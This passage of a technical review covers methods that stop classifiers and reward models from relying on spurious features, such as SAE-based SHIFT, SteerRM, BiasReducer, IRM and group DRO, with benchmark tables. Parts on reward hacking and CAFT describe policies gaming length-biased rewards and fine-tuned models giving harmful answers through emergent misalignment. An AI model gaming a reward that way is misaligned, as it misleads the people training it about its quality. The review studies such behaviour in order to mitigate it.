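| Original classifier | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
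| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| Sparse probing | 84.0 / 70.0 | 90.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 91.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

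Switching features off provided most of the improvement on Pythia but much less on the Gemma models, where most of the gain in profession accuracy came from retraining the head. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT reduced gender accuracy to 51.6%, close to the ideal, but the classifier got only 72.8% of professions right. Removing the features had evidently also disrupted the old head's classification of professions.

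The advantage over simpler methods was also smaller in larger models. On Gemma-2-9B, concept bottleneck probing and sparse probing came within one point of the best worst-group accuracy. These two professions are easy to tell apart for a model of that size, so the task is no longer a good way to compare the methods.

### When the most important features are accidents of training

Both searches rely on the top features in an importance ranking being meaningful. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this assumption often fails. They trained several SAEs on the same model and data with different random seeds, then ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose when each was removed. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features drawn at random.

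A few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens. Because of these *massive activations*, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models tested. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to reproduce this direction, but it can do so in many ways.

Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the representation is (2, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with activation 2 reproduces the representation exactly. Two features along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, each with activation √2, also reproduce it, because their second coordinates cancel. Switching off the first of these two features leaves (1, −1), which has half the original signal along (1, 0) and a second coordinate of −1 instead of 0. The loss rises sharply, so the feature looks important, even though a different seed would have produced a different pair.

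Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. The features that share the dominant direction make up about 1% of the dictionary, but in the worst-affected models they fill the top of the ranking.

Two repairs make the rankings of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features more consistent between runs. The first removes the dominant direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur in another run from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. The second leaves features aligned with the dominant direction out of the ranking, which needs no retraining and raised the share to between 77.5% and 96%. The corrected rankings were also more useful for changing behaviour. When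 the researchers used top-ranked features to flip Pythia-1.4B's choice between "is" and "are", the success rate rose from 0% to 37.5% with the first repair and 31.9% with the second.

Delisle and Tan say such rankings could be used to find spurious features in classifiers, but they did not repeat the SHIFT experiment. SHIFT's published results are probably less at risk than their headline figure suggests. SAEs that penalise the size of the activations had recurrence rates of 95% to 100%, because the pair of features in the example needs a total activation of 2.83, while the single feature needs 2. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind. The two Gemma models that Yin and colleagues used also did not have this problem. The risk is greater for someone who applies SHIFT to a model such as Qwen-2.5-7B with one of the newer SAEs, which limit only the number of active features.

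Massive activations also make SAEs look more complete than they are. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, and that unexplained part could easily include a shortcut.

### Scoring an autoencoder by the shortcuts it can remove

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality, the spurious-correlation-removal score:

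S = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

The score is (A_ablated − A_base)/(A_oracle − A_base), where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_ablated is its accuracy after the edit, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label without the bias. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means complete repair. In Marks and colleagues' Pythia results, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and the neuron version scores 0.44.

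The test replaces the person with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that rates how closely each feature relates to gender and to profession. Its ratings agreed only moderately with human ones (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession). A cheaper version needs no judge. It trains a probe for the shortcut and removes the N features that contribute most to that probe, where the contribution of feature i is

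(vᵢ · p) × (average activation with the attribute − average activation without it)

and p is the probe's weight vector. This version requires labels for the shortcut, so it no longer tests SHIFT's main selling point.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the score and advises against using it. One test used artificial data built from 16,384 known features, so it could measure how well each SAE had recovered them. When the test removed ten features, better SAEs tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.65), but a perfect dictionary still scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it removed 500, better SAEs tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.64).

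Removing a fixed number of features may explain part of this. If a perfect dictionary represents the shortcut with a single feature, removing ten also removes nine that represent something else. When a poor dictionary spreads the shortcut over many features, more of the ten represent the shortcut, so less useful information is lost.

The score was also unstable on a real language model. On two of four SAEs, it fell as training went on, even with only ten features removed. It also varied when the test was repeated on one unchanged SAE. The average score there was only 0.17, and two single runs would have to differ by about 0.03 to count as different.

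These problems affect how researchers compare SAEs. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains how each feature's detecting and writing directions relate, and uses the score as evidence that this separates features better. On Pythia-160M, aligned SAEs scored higher than ordinary ones at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, they scored higher when many features were active but slightly lower when few were. Given Chanin's findings, the small differences on Gemma are weak evidence about which SAE is better.

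The audit does not undermine the SHIFT results, because those experiments directly measured their goal, which was accuracy on balanced biographies. However, such a repair does not show that the dictionary as a whole is good.

### Removing directions during fine-tuning

SHIFT corrects a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same kind of interpretation earlier, while a language model is learning a new task. A person first identifies directions that represent unwanted concepts, from an SAE or from the main directions of variation in the activations. During fine-tuning, each chosen layer then replaces h with

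h − V Vᵀ h

where the columns of V are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the unwanted directions. Fine-tuning cannot lower the loss by strengthening the model's use of these directions at those layers, so it has to find another way to fit the data.

The main test of CAFT was on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. CAFT reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training data or reducing performance on the training task. As with SHIFT, the result depends on a person finding the right directions. Later layers could also rebuild the removed concept, as they can after any linear erasure.

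### Why reward models learn shortcuts

Developers often train a language model with the help of a second network, the *reward model*, which scores its answers. The model in training is called the *policy*. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Most have a linear head, so the difference between the two scores is

w · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ represent the preferred and the rejected answer. Any attribute that is more common in preferred answers helps to predict the preference, so training gives it weight. If people tend to prefer longer, neatly formatted, confident or flattering answers, the reward model learns to value those attributes even when the answer is wrong.

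This is the two-feature example with answer quality as the core feature and length as the spurious one. But a reward model is tested harder than a classifier, because the policy is trained to produce answers that score highly. Making an answer longer is usually easier than making it more correct, so the policy can produce answers that are longer but no better, a form of *reward hacking*.

RM-Bench tests how much reward models rely on style by varying the presentation of correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer has the more elaborate format on the Easy split, both answers have the same format on the Normal split, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate format on the Hard split. Six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 88.1% on Easy, 74.2% on Normal and 46.2% on Hard, where guessing would give 50%.

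### SteerRM: switching off formatting features

The figures for those six models come from *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a reward model without training anything. The method uses existing SAEs for the underlying language model and has three steps.

1. Generate 500 answers with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text, lists) and a plain copy of each with the same words.
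2. For every feature, compute the difference in average activation between the formatted and the plain copy. Rank features by the mean of this difference divided by its variance, after rescaling both, so that features with a large and consistent response come first. Keep the top ten.
3. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, set these ten features to zero and pass the SAE's reconstruction on to the next layer.

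The edits are limited to the first ten layers because the SAEs reproduced the reward model's activations poorly in later layers. This mattered little, since most formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. One of them responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

The table gives the average accuracy over the six models, in per cent.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
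| SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Subtracting the average difference | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

SteerRM raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1. Some loss on Easy is inevitable, since formatting pointed to the right answer there. The gap between Easy and Hard fell from 42 points to 30, so SteerRM removed less than a third of it. If the models had stopped using style altogether, the three accuracy figures would be about equal. Other differences in style between the answers may account for part of the remaining gap.

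The last row shows a simpler method that subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain representations from every answer's representation. Sun and colleagues conclude from its collapse that sparse features are a prerequisite for effective debiasing, but the comparison does not support so strong a claim, because the method subtracts the same vector whether or not an answer contains formatting. Just before a linear head, this would change all scores equally and leave comparisons between answers unchanged. In earlier layers, it shifts plain answers' representations away from the values that later layers normally receive. A projection such as Mean Projection would have been a fairer comparison, because it removes only each answer's component along that direction.

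The method also raised Hard accuracy from 39.1% to 44.8% in a reward model built on Gemma, and it worked on another kind of bias. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 pairs lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

Reusing one model's features on another was less successful. Ten features found on one reward model raised Hard accuracy on Tulu, another of the six, from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%. Tulu now did better when the correct answer was the plain one, so the edit had replaced a preference for formatting with a preference against it. Judged by the Hard split alone, this was the most successful correction, but Tulu's average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%.

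Sun and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected rewards, so their results concern the scoring of fixed answers only.

### BiasReducer: changing the weights of the reward head

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit only the head and leave the representation unchanged. For each new dataset, their method selects which attributes to correct from a list that includes length, formatting, confidence, flattery and emoji use.

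A network similar to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns one coordinate zₐ for each attribute a from the differences between preferred and rejected answers. Ordinary SAE training does not determine which attribute each coordinate represents, so two additional signals are used to assign them. For example, the length coordinate has to follow the difference in word count between real answers and move in the right direction when someone deliberately lengthens or shortens an answer.

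The method then computes the covariance Cₐ between the representation and zₐ, and changes the head's weights w to

w′ = w − λ (w·Cₐ)/(Cₐ·Cₐ) Cₐ

The formula comes from linear concept erasure. The edit changes the covariance between the reward and the attribute from w·Cₐ to (1 − λ)(w·Cₐ). With λ = 0.5 the covariance halves, and with λ = 1 the reward no longer correlates with length. The method uses the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference data within a fixed limit.

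That limit is important because longer answers are sometimes better. Forcing the overall covariance to zero would also remove some credit for quality, just as LEACE removed some information about the bird along with the background.

For a new dataset, the method ranks attributes by how strongly the original reward varies with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies up to four of the edits with the best combined rank. This step needs answers but no preference labels. With 200 answers per subset of the data, the method made the same selection as with the full set in 97% of trials.

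Liu and colleagues compared BiasReducer with two methods that train the reward model further. One follows RRM, an earlier method that augments the training data so that attributes unrelated to the prompt no longer predict which answer wins. The other, intervention fine-tuning, trains on a mix of the deliberately rewritten answers and ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five reward models. Arena-StyleConflict contains real human preferences that go against the usual stylistic cues, and JudgeBiasBench covers a range of biases.

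| | Original | RRM | Intervention fine-tuning | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard split | 52.5 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 73.9 |

BiasReducer had the best average on every benchmark, although RRM did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. The comparison with intervention fine-tuning is more informative because both methods learn from the same kind of rewritten answers. BiasReducer, which uses these answers to find a direction and edit one weight vector, worked better than training on them.

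All three benchmarks focus on cases where superficial attributes mislead, so a correction raises scores even if it goes too far, as the Tulu result illustrates. The fixed limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, but an equivalent of the Easy split would show the harm from overcorrection more clearly.

In an ablation, Liu and colleagues replaced Cₐ with the direction the SAE uses to write the feature, and the gains from a single edit fell from 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. An SAE feature can thus detect an attribute well even when its own direction is nearly useless for correcting the head. Concept directions in image classifiers had the same problem.

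### Separating the reward during training

Another approach is to separate the unwanted feature while training the reward model. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues train two linear heads on one shared representation. They train the first head's score to correlate with response length, the second's not to, and the sum of the two to predict human preferences. They then discard the first head and train the policy on the second. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and improved the policy.

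ODIN and BiasReducer are both meant to produce a reward that does not covary with length. ODIN could learn quality features that ordinary training neglected, while BiasReducer works on a finished model and can handle a different attribute for each dataset. Liu and colleagues' tests of two training methods do not show whether ODIN or BiasReducer is better, because both methods continued to train an ordinary reward model without separating its representation.

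### Does the policy improve?

A better score on fixed pairs matters only if it leads to a better policy. Liu and colleagues tested whether it does by training two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the original and edited versions of the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the answers for quality from 1 to 10. It also rated them for needless length and flattery, where lower is better.

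| | Quality | Needless length | Flattery | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Trained on original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Trained on edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Trained on original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Trained on edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

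With the original reward, Qwen's answers grew by 57 words and hardly improved, which is consistent with reward hacking on length. With the edited reward, they grew by 11 words and improved more. For Llama, the edit didn't affect quality but made answers shorter and less flattering. The edited reward had similar benefits when the policy stayed fixed and the reward model only picked the best of up to 256 answers.

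This is direct evidence that a correction confined to the reward head can remain effective when a policy is trained to maximise the reward, at least at this scale. But RM-Mistral-7B was a favourable choice because it had the largest gains of the five reward models on two of the three benchmarks, including a rise from 20.3% to 56.1% on Arena-StyleConflict, where the average gain was half as large. A reward model with a weaker bias would leave less for the edit to correct. The policies were also small, and a stronger one might increase its reward through attributes that the corrections do not cover.

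## How do training methods keep a network from relying on an unstable feature?

Invariant training has to separate stable features from unstable ones while the network is learning, which requires information beyond the inputs and task labels. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses data divided into environments, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses group labels, and adversarial removal uses labels for the unwanted attribute.

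### Invariant risk minimisation

In an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. Pooling and shuffling the photographs hides this difference, but keeping them separated by country shows that the link between cows and grass varies, which is a reason not to rely on it.

IRM looks for a representation on which a single head is the best possible head in every environment at once. Write Φ for the layers that compute the representation, w for the head and Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. The objective is

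min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w′∘Φ) over all heads w′, for every e

This problem has two levels, because checking the condition for one candidate Φ means solving a separate training problem in each environment.

A regression example shows which representations the condition rules out. Let x₁ have variance σ², let y be x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and let x₂ be y plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best linear predictor of y from both features gives x₁ and x₂ the weights 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best linear predictor from x₁ alone has a weight of 1 in both. So a representation meets the condition if it keeps x₁ and drops x₂, but not if it keeps both. An empty representation also meets the condition, but it predicts badly, so the loss term rules it out.

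Solving the two-level problem exactly is impractical for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues considered penalising the distance between w and each environment's best head, but this penalty behaves badly. As the representation shrinks x₂ towards zero, the best heads compensate with ever larger weights, so the penalty grows without limit and then drops to zero once x₂ is gone. They settled on a penalty that needs no inner training problem:

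min over f of Σₑ [Rᵉ(f) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²]

Here f is the score from the whole network, and w is a dummy head, a single number fixed at 1. If multiplying all the scores by a slightly different number would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative with respect to w is not zero there, and training adds a penalty to the loss.

The best-known test in Invariant Risk Minimization uses coloured digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so even a model that recognises every digit predicts only 75% of the labels correctly. Each digit is then coloured red or green, with the colour matching the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

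A rule that uses only colour should give a score of log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 in the first environment and log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 in the second, but a score of 1.73 fits the pooled data best. At that score, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output scale is 1.73 · (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second. Squaring and adding these gives a total penalty of 0.015λ. A rule that uses only the digit should score log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both environments, so its penalty is zero. The colour rule has the lower average loss, 0.42 compared with 0.56, so when losses and penalties are summed over both environments, the digit rule has the lower total only if λ is above about 19.

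The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs for the trained networks.

| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible rule without colour | 75 | 75 |

IRM achieved most of the accuracy of a network trained without colour, using data from two environments and no labels identifying colour as the unstable feature.

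### How many environments does IRM need?

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the main guarantee in the original paper covers only linear representations with linear heads. For an input with d dimensions and a representation of rank r, the guarantee requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, or 910 when d = 1,000 and r = 100. Arjovsky and colleagues call this result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They also report that they could not extend the guarantee to the nonlinear case.

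In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) derived a sharper condition for IRM to succeed. In their model, each example has core features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and dₑ unstable features, whose averages depend on both the label and the environment. They assume unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective rather than a small sample. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than dₑ environments, except in degenerate cases. With dₑ or fewer environments, and linearly independent averages for the unstable features, another predictor that uses unstable features also satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower loss than the right one.

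With too few training environments, a combination of unstable features can meet IRM's criterion for a core feature. Suppose there are two environments and two independent unstable features, each with variance 1 within each class. Positive examples average (2, 0) on these features in the first environment and (0, 2) in the second, and negative examples have the opposite signs. Each feature predicts the label in one environment and is useless in the other. But their sum divided by √2 averages √2 for positive examples in both environments, also with variance 1, so the same weight on it is best in both and it meets the criterion. In a new environment where positive examples average (−2, −2), this combination usually predicts the wrong label. A third training environment would usually have shown that it is unstable.

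This may also explain why IRM did well on the coloured digits, where there were two training environments and only one unstable feature, colour. However, the images are not a linear mixture.

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that passes the practical penalty and still fails. They draw a ball around the average of the unstable features in each training environment, for each label, large enough to hold nearly all of its examples. Inside the balls the network discards the unstable features. Outside them it keeps everything and behaves like a network from ordinary training. Only the training examples outside the balls contribute to the penalty, and their share is at most

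exp(−dₑ · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

where ε sets the size of the balls. With 100 unstable features and ε = 2, this is about four examples in a million. Yet in a test environment far enough from all the training ones, nearly every example falls outside the balls. If the unstable features also reverse strongly enough there, and the ordinary predictor's use of them had worked in each training environment, the error rate exceeds 97.5%, less a term that shrinks with distance.

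This existence proof shows that a small penalty guarantees nothing about how a network behaves in environments far from the training ones. It does not show that gradient descent would find such a network, and there is no obvious reason why it would learn a boundary that follows the training data so closely. The same construction applies to several related objectives, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered every case likely to arise, ordinary training or group DRO should do as well as IRM.

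### Group DRO

Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g]

Always training on the current worst group makes learning jump between groups. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight q_g and update the weights along with the network:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · ℓ_g), then divide all the weights by their sum

Each example's gradient step is proportional to its group's weight. Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25, their losses stay at 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, and η is 0.01. If every group's weight is updated at each step, then after 100 steps the last group has exp(1.9) ≈ 6.7 times the weight of each other group, or 69% of the total. Updating the weights adds less than 5% to training time.

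On its own, this objective often achieves little. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, including the worst one. Changing the group weights then has little effect, although the network may still misclassify new examples from the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to prevent the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by heavily penalizing large network weights or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent for ordinary training and for group DRO.

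| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Heavy weight penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

Regularisation without group DRO made the image classifiers worse. When a network cannot fit all the data, minimising the average loss leaves the smallest groups poorly fitted. The weight penalty was 10,000 times the usual value for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. It did not help the BERT model on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

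The network still overfits small groups more than large ones. With the heavy penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples. This adds 0.13C for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02C for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. If C is too large, training favours the small groups to the detriment of the large ones.

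Sampling all groups equally often is simpler than group DRO and comes fairly close to it on the image tasks. In the same paper, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for fully tuned group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, against 77.7%, because the network overfitted the rarest group. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists 72.0% for balanced sampling on CivilComments and 70.0% for group DRO. The adaptive weights therefore matter most when some groups are harder to learn than their size suggests.

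The choice of groups matters more than the update rule. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, minimising the loss in the worst environment leads to a solution that training on some fixed weighting of the environments could also produce. In the regression example, every such solution still relies heavily on x₂. Sagawa and colleagues define groups by both the label and the spurious feature, so examples that break the usual link between the two form their own groups. A rule that relies on the background gets every example in those groups wrong.

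### Adversarial removal

Adversarial removal trains a second classifier to detect the unwanted information in the network's representation, and trains the representation so that this classifier fails. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) designed the method for a slightly different problem, in which a developer has labelled images from one source and unlabelled images from the source where the network will be used.

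The network has early layers with parameters θ_f, which compute the representation, and a head with parameters θ_y, which predicts the label. A second classifier with parameters θ_d reads the same representation and predicts which source the image came from. With L_y and L_d for the two losses and μ for the step size, each training step makes these changes:

θ_y ← θ_y − μ · ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ · ∂L_d/∂θ_d

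θ_f ← θ_f − μ · (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ · ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

Both classifiers lower their own losses, but the minus sign before λ makes the early layers raise the second classifier's loss, so they move towards a representation from which the source is hard to predict. Ganin and Lempitsky implemented this with a *gradient reversal layer* between the representation and the second classifier. The layer leaves its input unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass, so standard training software needs no other change. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) develops the same design, usually called DANN.

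Training can remove a biased feature by having the second classifier predict that feature instead of the source. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, describes this use and explains that an outlier can produce a very large gradient in the second classifier and that reversing this gradient can make training unstable. One remedy is to cap the size of the gradient.

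Even if training goes smoothly, the method may enforce the wrong kind of invariance. A representation with the same distribution in every environment cannot reflect real differences between environments. In the regression example, x₁ is the stable feature, but its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so matching the distributions would distort it. If waterbirds are more common in one environment, the bound on error rates described earlier implies that matching forces classification errors. Kumar and colleagues showed that adversarial training can also damage the core feature when the unstable feature is correlated with the label.

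A conditional version matches the distributions only among examples with the same label, so unequal class sizes are no longer a problem. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that it could in principle solve the coloured-digit task as well as IRM does, because the digits themselves have the same distribution in every environment. It would fail if, for example, one environment contained more sevens than another.

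### Adding a branch that absorbs the shortcut

*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) introduced the *feature sieve*, which also uses an extra classifier but needs no labels for the shortcut. The extra classifier is small and learns to predict the ordinary class label from an early layer, so it can use only features that are simple to compute. At intervals, training changes the early layers so that this classifier assigns equal probability to every class, which forces the later layers to use other features.

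The sieve assumes that shortcuts are simpler than core features. In Shah and colleagues' stacked images, which place an easy digit above a harder photograph, this holds if the photograph is the core feature, but if the digit is the core feature, the sieve would wrongly suppress it.

*BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) takes nearly the opposite approach. During training, it takes features from a separate network that recognises the biased attribute and adds them to the main network's representation. The two-feature example from the start of the report suggests why this can work. The ideal score there is 2.20c + 2.94s, where s is the shortcut. If the added features already supply 2.94s, the main network can lower the loss by learning 2.20c, but learning s as well would not lower it further. Removing the added features after training then leaves a score of 2.20c. If the added features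 capture only part of the shortcut, the main network can still lower the loss by learning the rest.

### The challenge from ordinary training

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had also worked on the original IRM paper, tested whether such methods beat ordinary training when all use the same network, data augmentation and tuning effort. They compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, each divided into environments, and trained 45,900 networks. For each test, they held out one environment, trained on the others and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm.

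The table shows accuracy in per cent on the hidden environment, averaged over the choice of hidden environment. The first two columns show results with settings chosen using held-out images from the training environments. The last two show results with settings chosen using images from the hidden environment, which a developer would not normally have.

| | All seven datasets | Coloured digits | All seven, tuned on hidden environment | Coloured digits, tuned on hidden environment |
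|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 51.8 | 69.2 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 52.0 | 68.4 | 61.2 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 51.5 | 68.2 | 58.3 |

No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, however the settings were chosen. Most of the deficit for IRM and group DRO came from one dataset, DomainNet, where they scored 35.7% and 33.7%, compared with 41.2% for ordinary training.

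On the coloured digits, IRM's advantage of almost 12 points vanished when the settings were tuned on validation images from the training environments. Colour predicts the label well in those environments, so settings that let the network use colour score best. Holding out one training environment for validation worked even worse, giving 36.3% accuracy for IRM and 34.2% for ordinary training. There are only two training environments, so holding one out leaves a single environment to train on during tuning, and IRM works by comparing environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

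The benchmark is weaker evidence about shortcuts than its size suggests. In every dataset except the coloured digits, the environments differ in how the images look (photographs and cartoons, for instance) but probably not in how an image relates to its label. There is no reason to expect IRM to help unless the training environments contain a shortcut that varies in strength. Arjovsky and colleagues had already argued that ordinary training should do well when people label the images by looking at them and a single predictor could be right in every environment. The benchmark also used whole environments as the groups for group DRO, so it did not test the version that did well on Waterbirds.

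### Newer tests

Results on text had also been mixed. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, cite earlier work in which IRM hardly helped when the environments were natural genres of writing, but did better when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias. Their own study examines whether IRM's success depends on how the shortcut arises. They created shortcuts in three ways:

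- **Label-generated.** The label determines which extra word they insert, with 70% reliability in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted feature. The feature reflects that variable with 1% errors in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection.** They keep more of the texts in which a feature happens to agree with the label, so that these make up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other.

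In the test data, the shortcut always indicated the wrong label. The table shows test accuracy (%) for ordinary training and then IRM on predicting whether a book review is helpful, a news article's topic, and a film's genre.

| | Book reviews | News | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

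IRM did better in all nine cases but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training data. When the shortcut was equally strong in both environments, there was no difference for IRM to detect, so it behaved like ordinary training. A small difference in the shortcut's strength was often enough for IRM to help, and larger differences tended to help more.

Grunenwald and colleagues then used real gender correlations in Bias in Bios. They paired a typically male profession with a typically female one and sampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other. On test data with the correlation reversed, average accuracy over ten pairs rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, where a network is more likely to rely on gender. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4%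 to 47.1%, still below chance.

A shortcut with a meaning of its own was harder to remove without losing accuracy on unaltered text. In an experiment on film reviews, the name Morgan Freeman was associated with positive reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones. With λ = 100, IRM raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. With λ = 10, overall test accuracy was 74.5%, slightly above the 73.9% from ordinary training, but the names still had most of their influence on predictions.

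These are the clearest positive results for IRM so far, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers built the environments around one known shortcut, and by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, two environments can be enough in that case. They also froze the language model and trained only a linear head. The study therefore shows that IRM's objective can choose good weights for an existing representation. It did not test whether training the whole network with IRM would produce a better representation.

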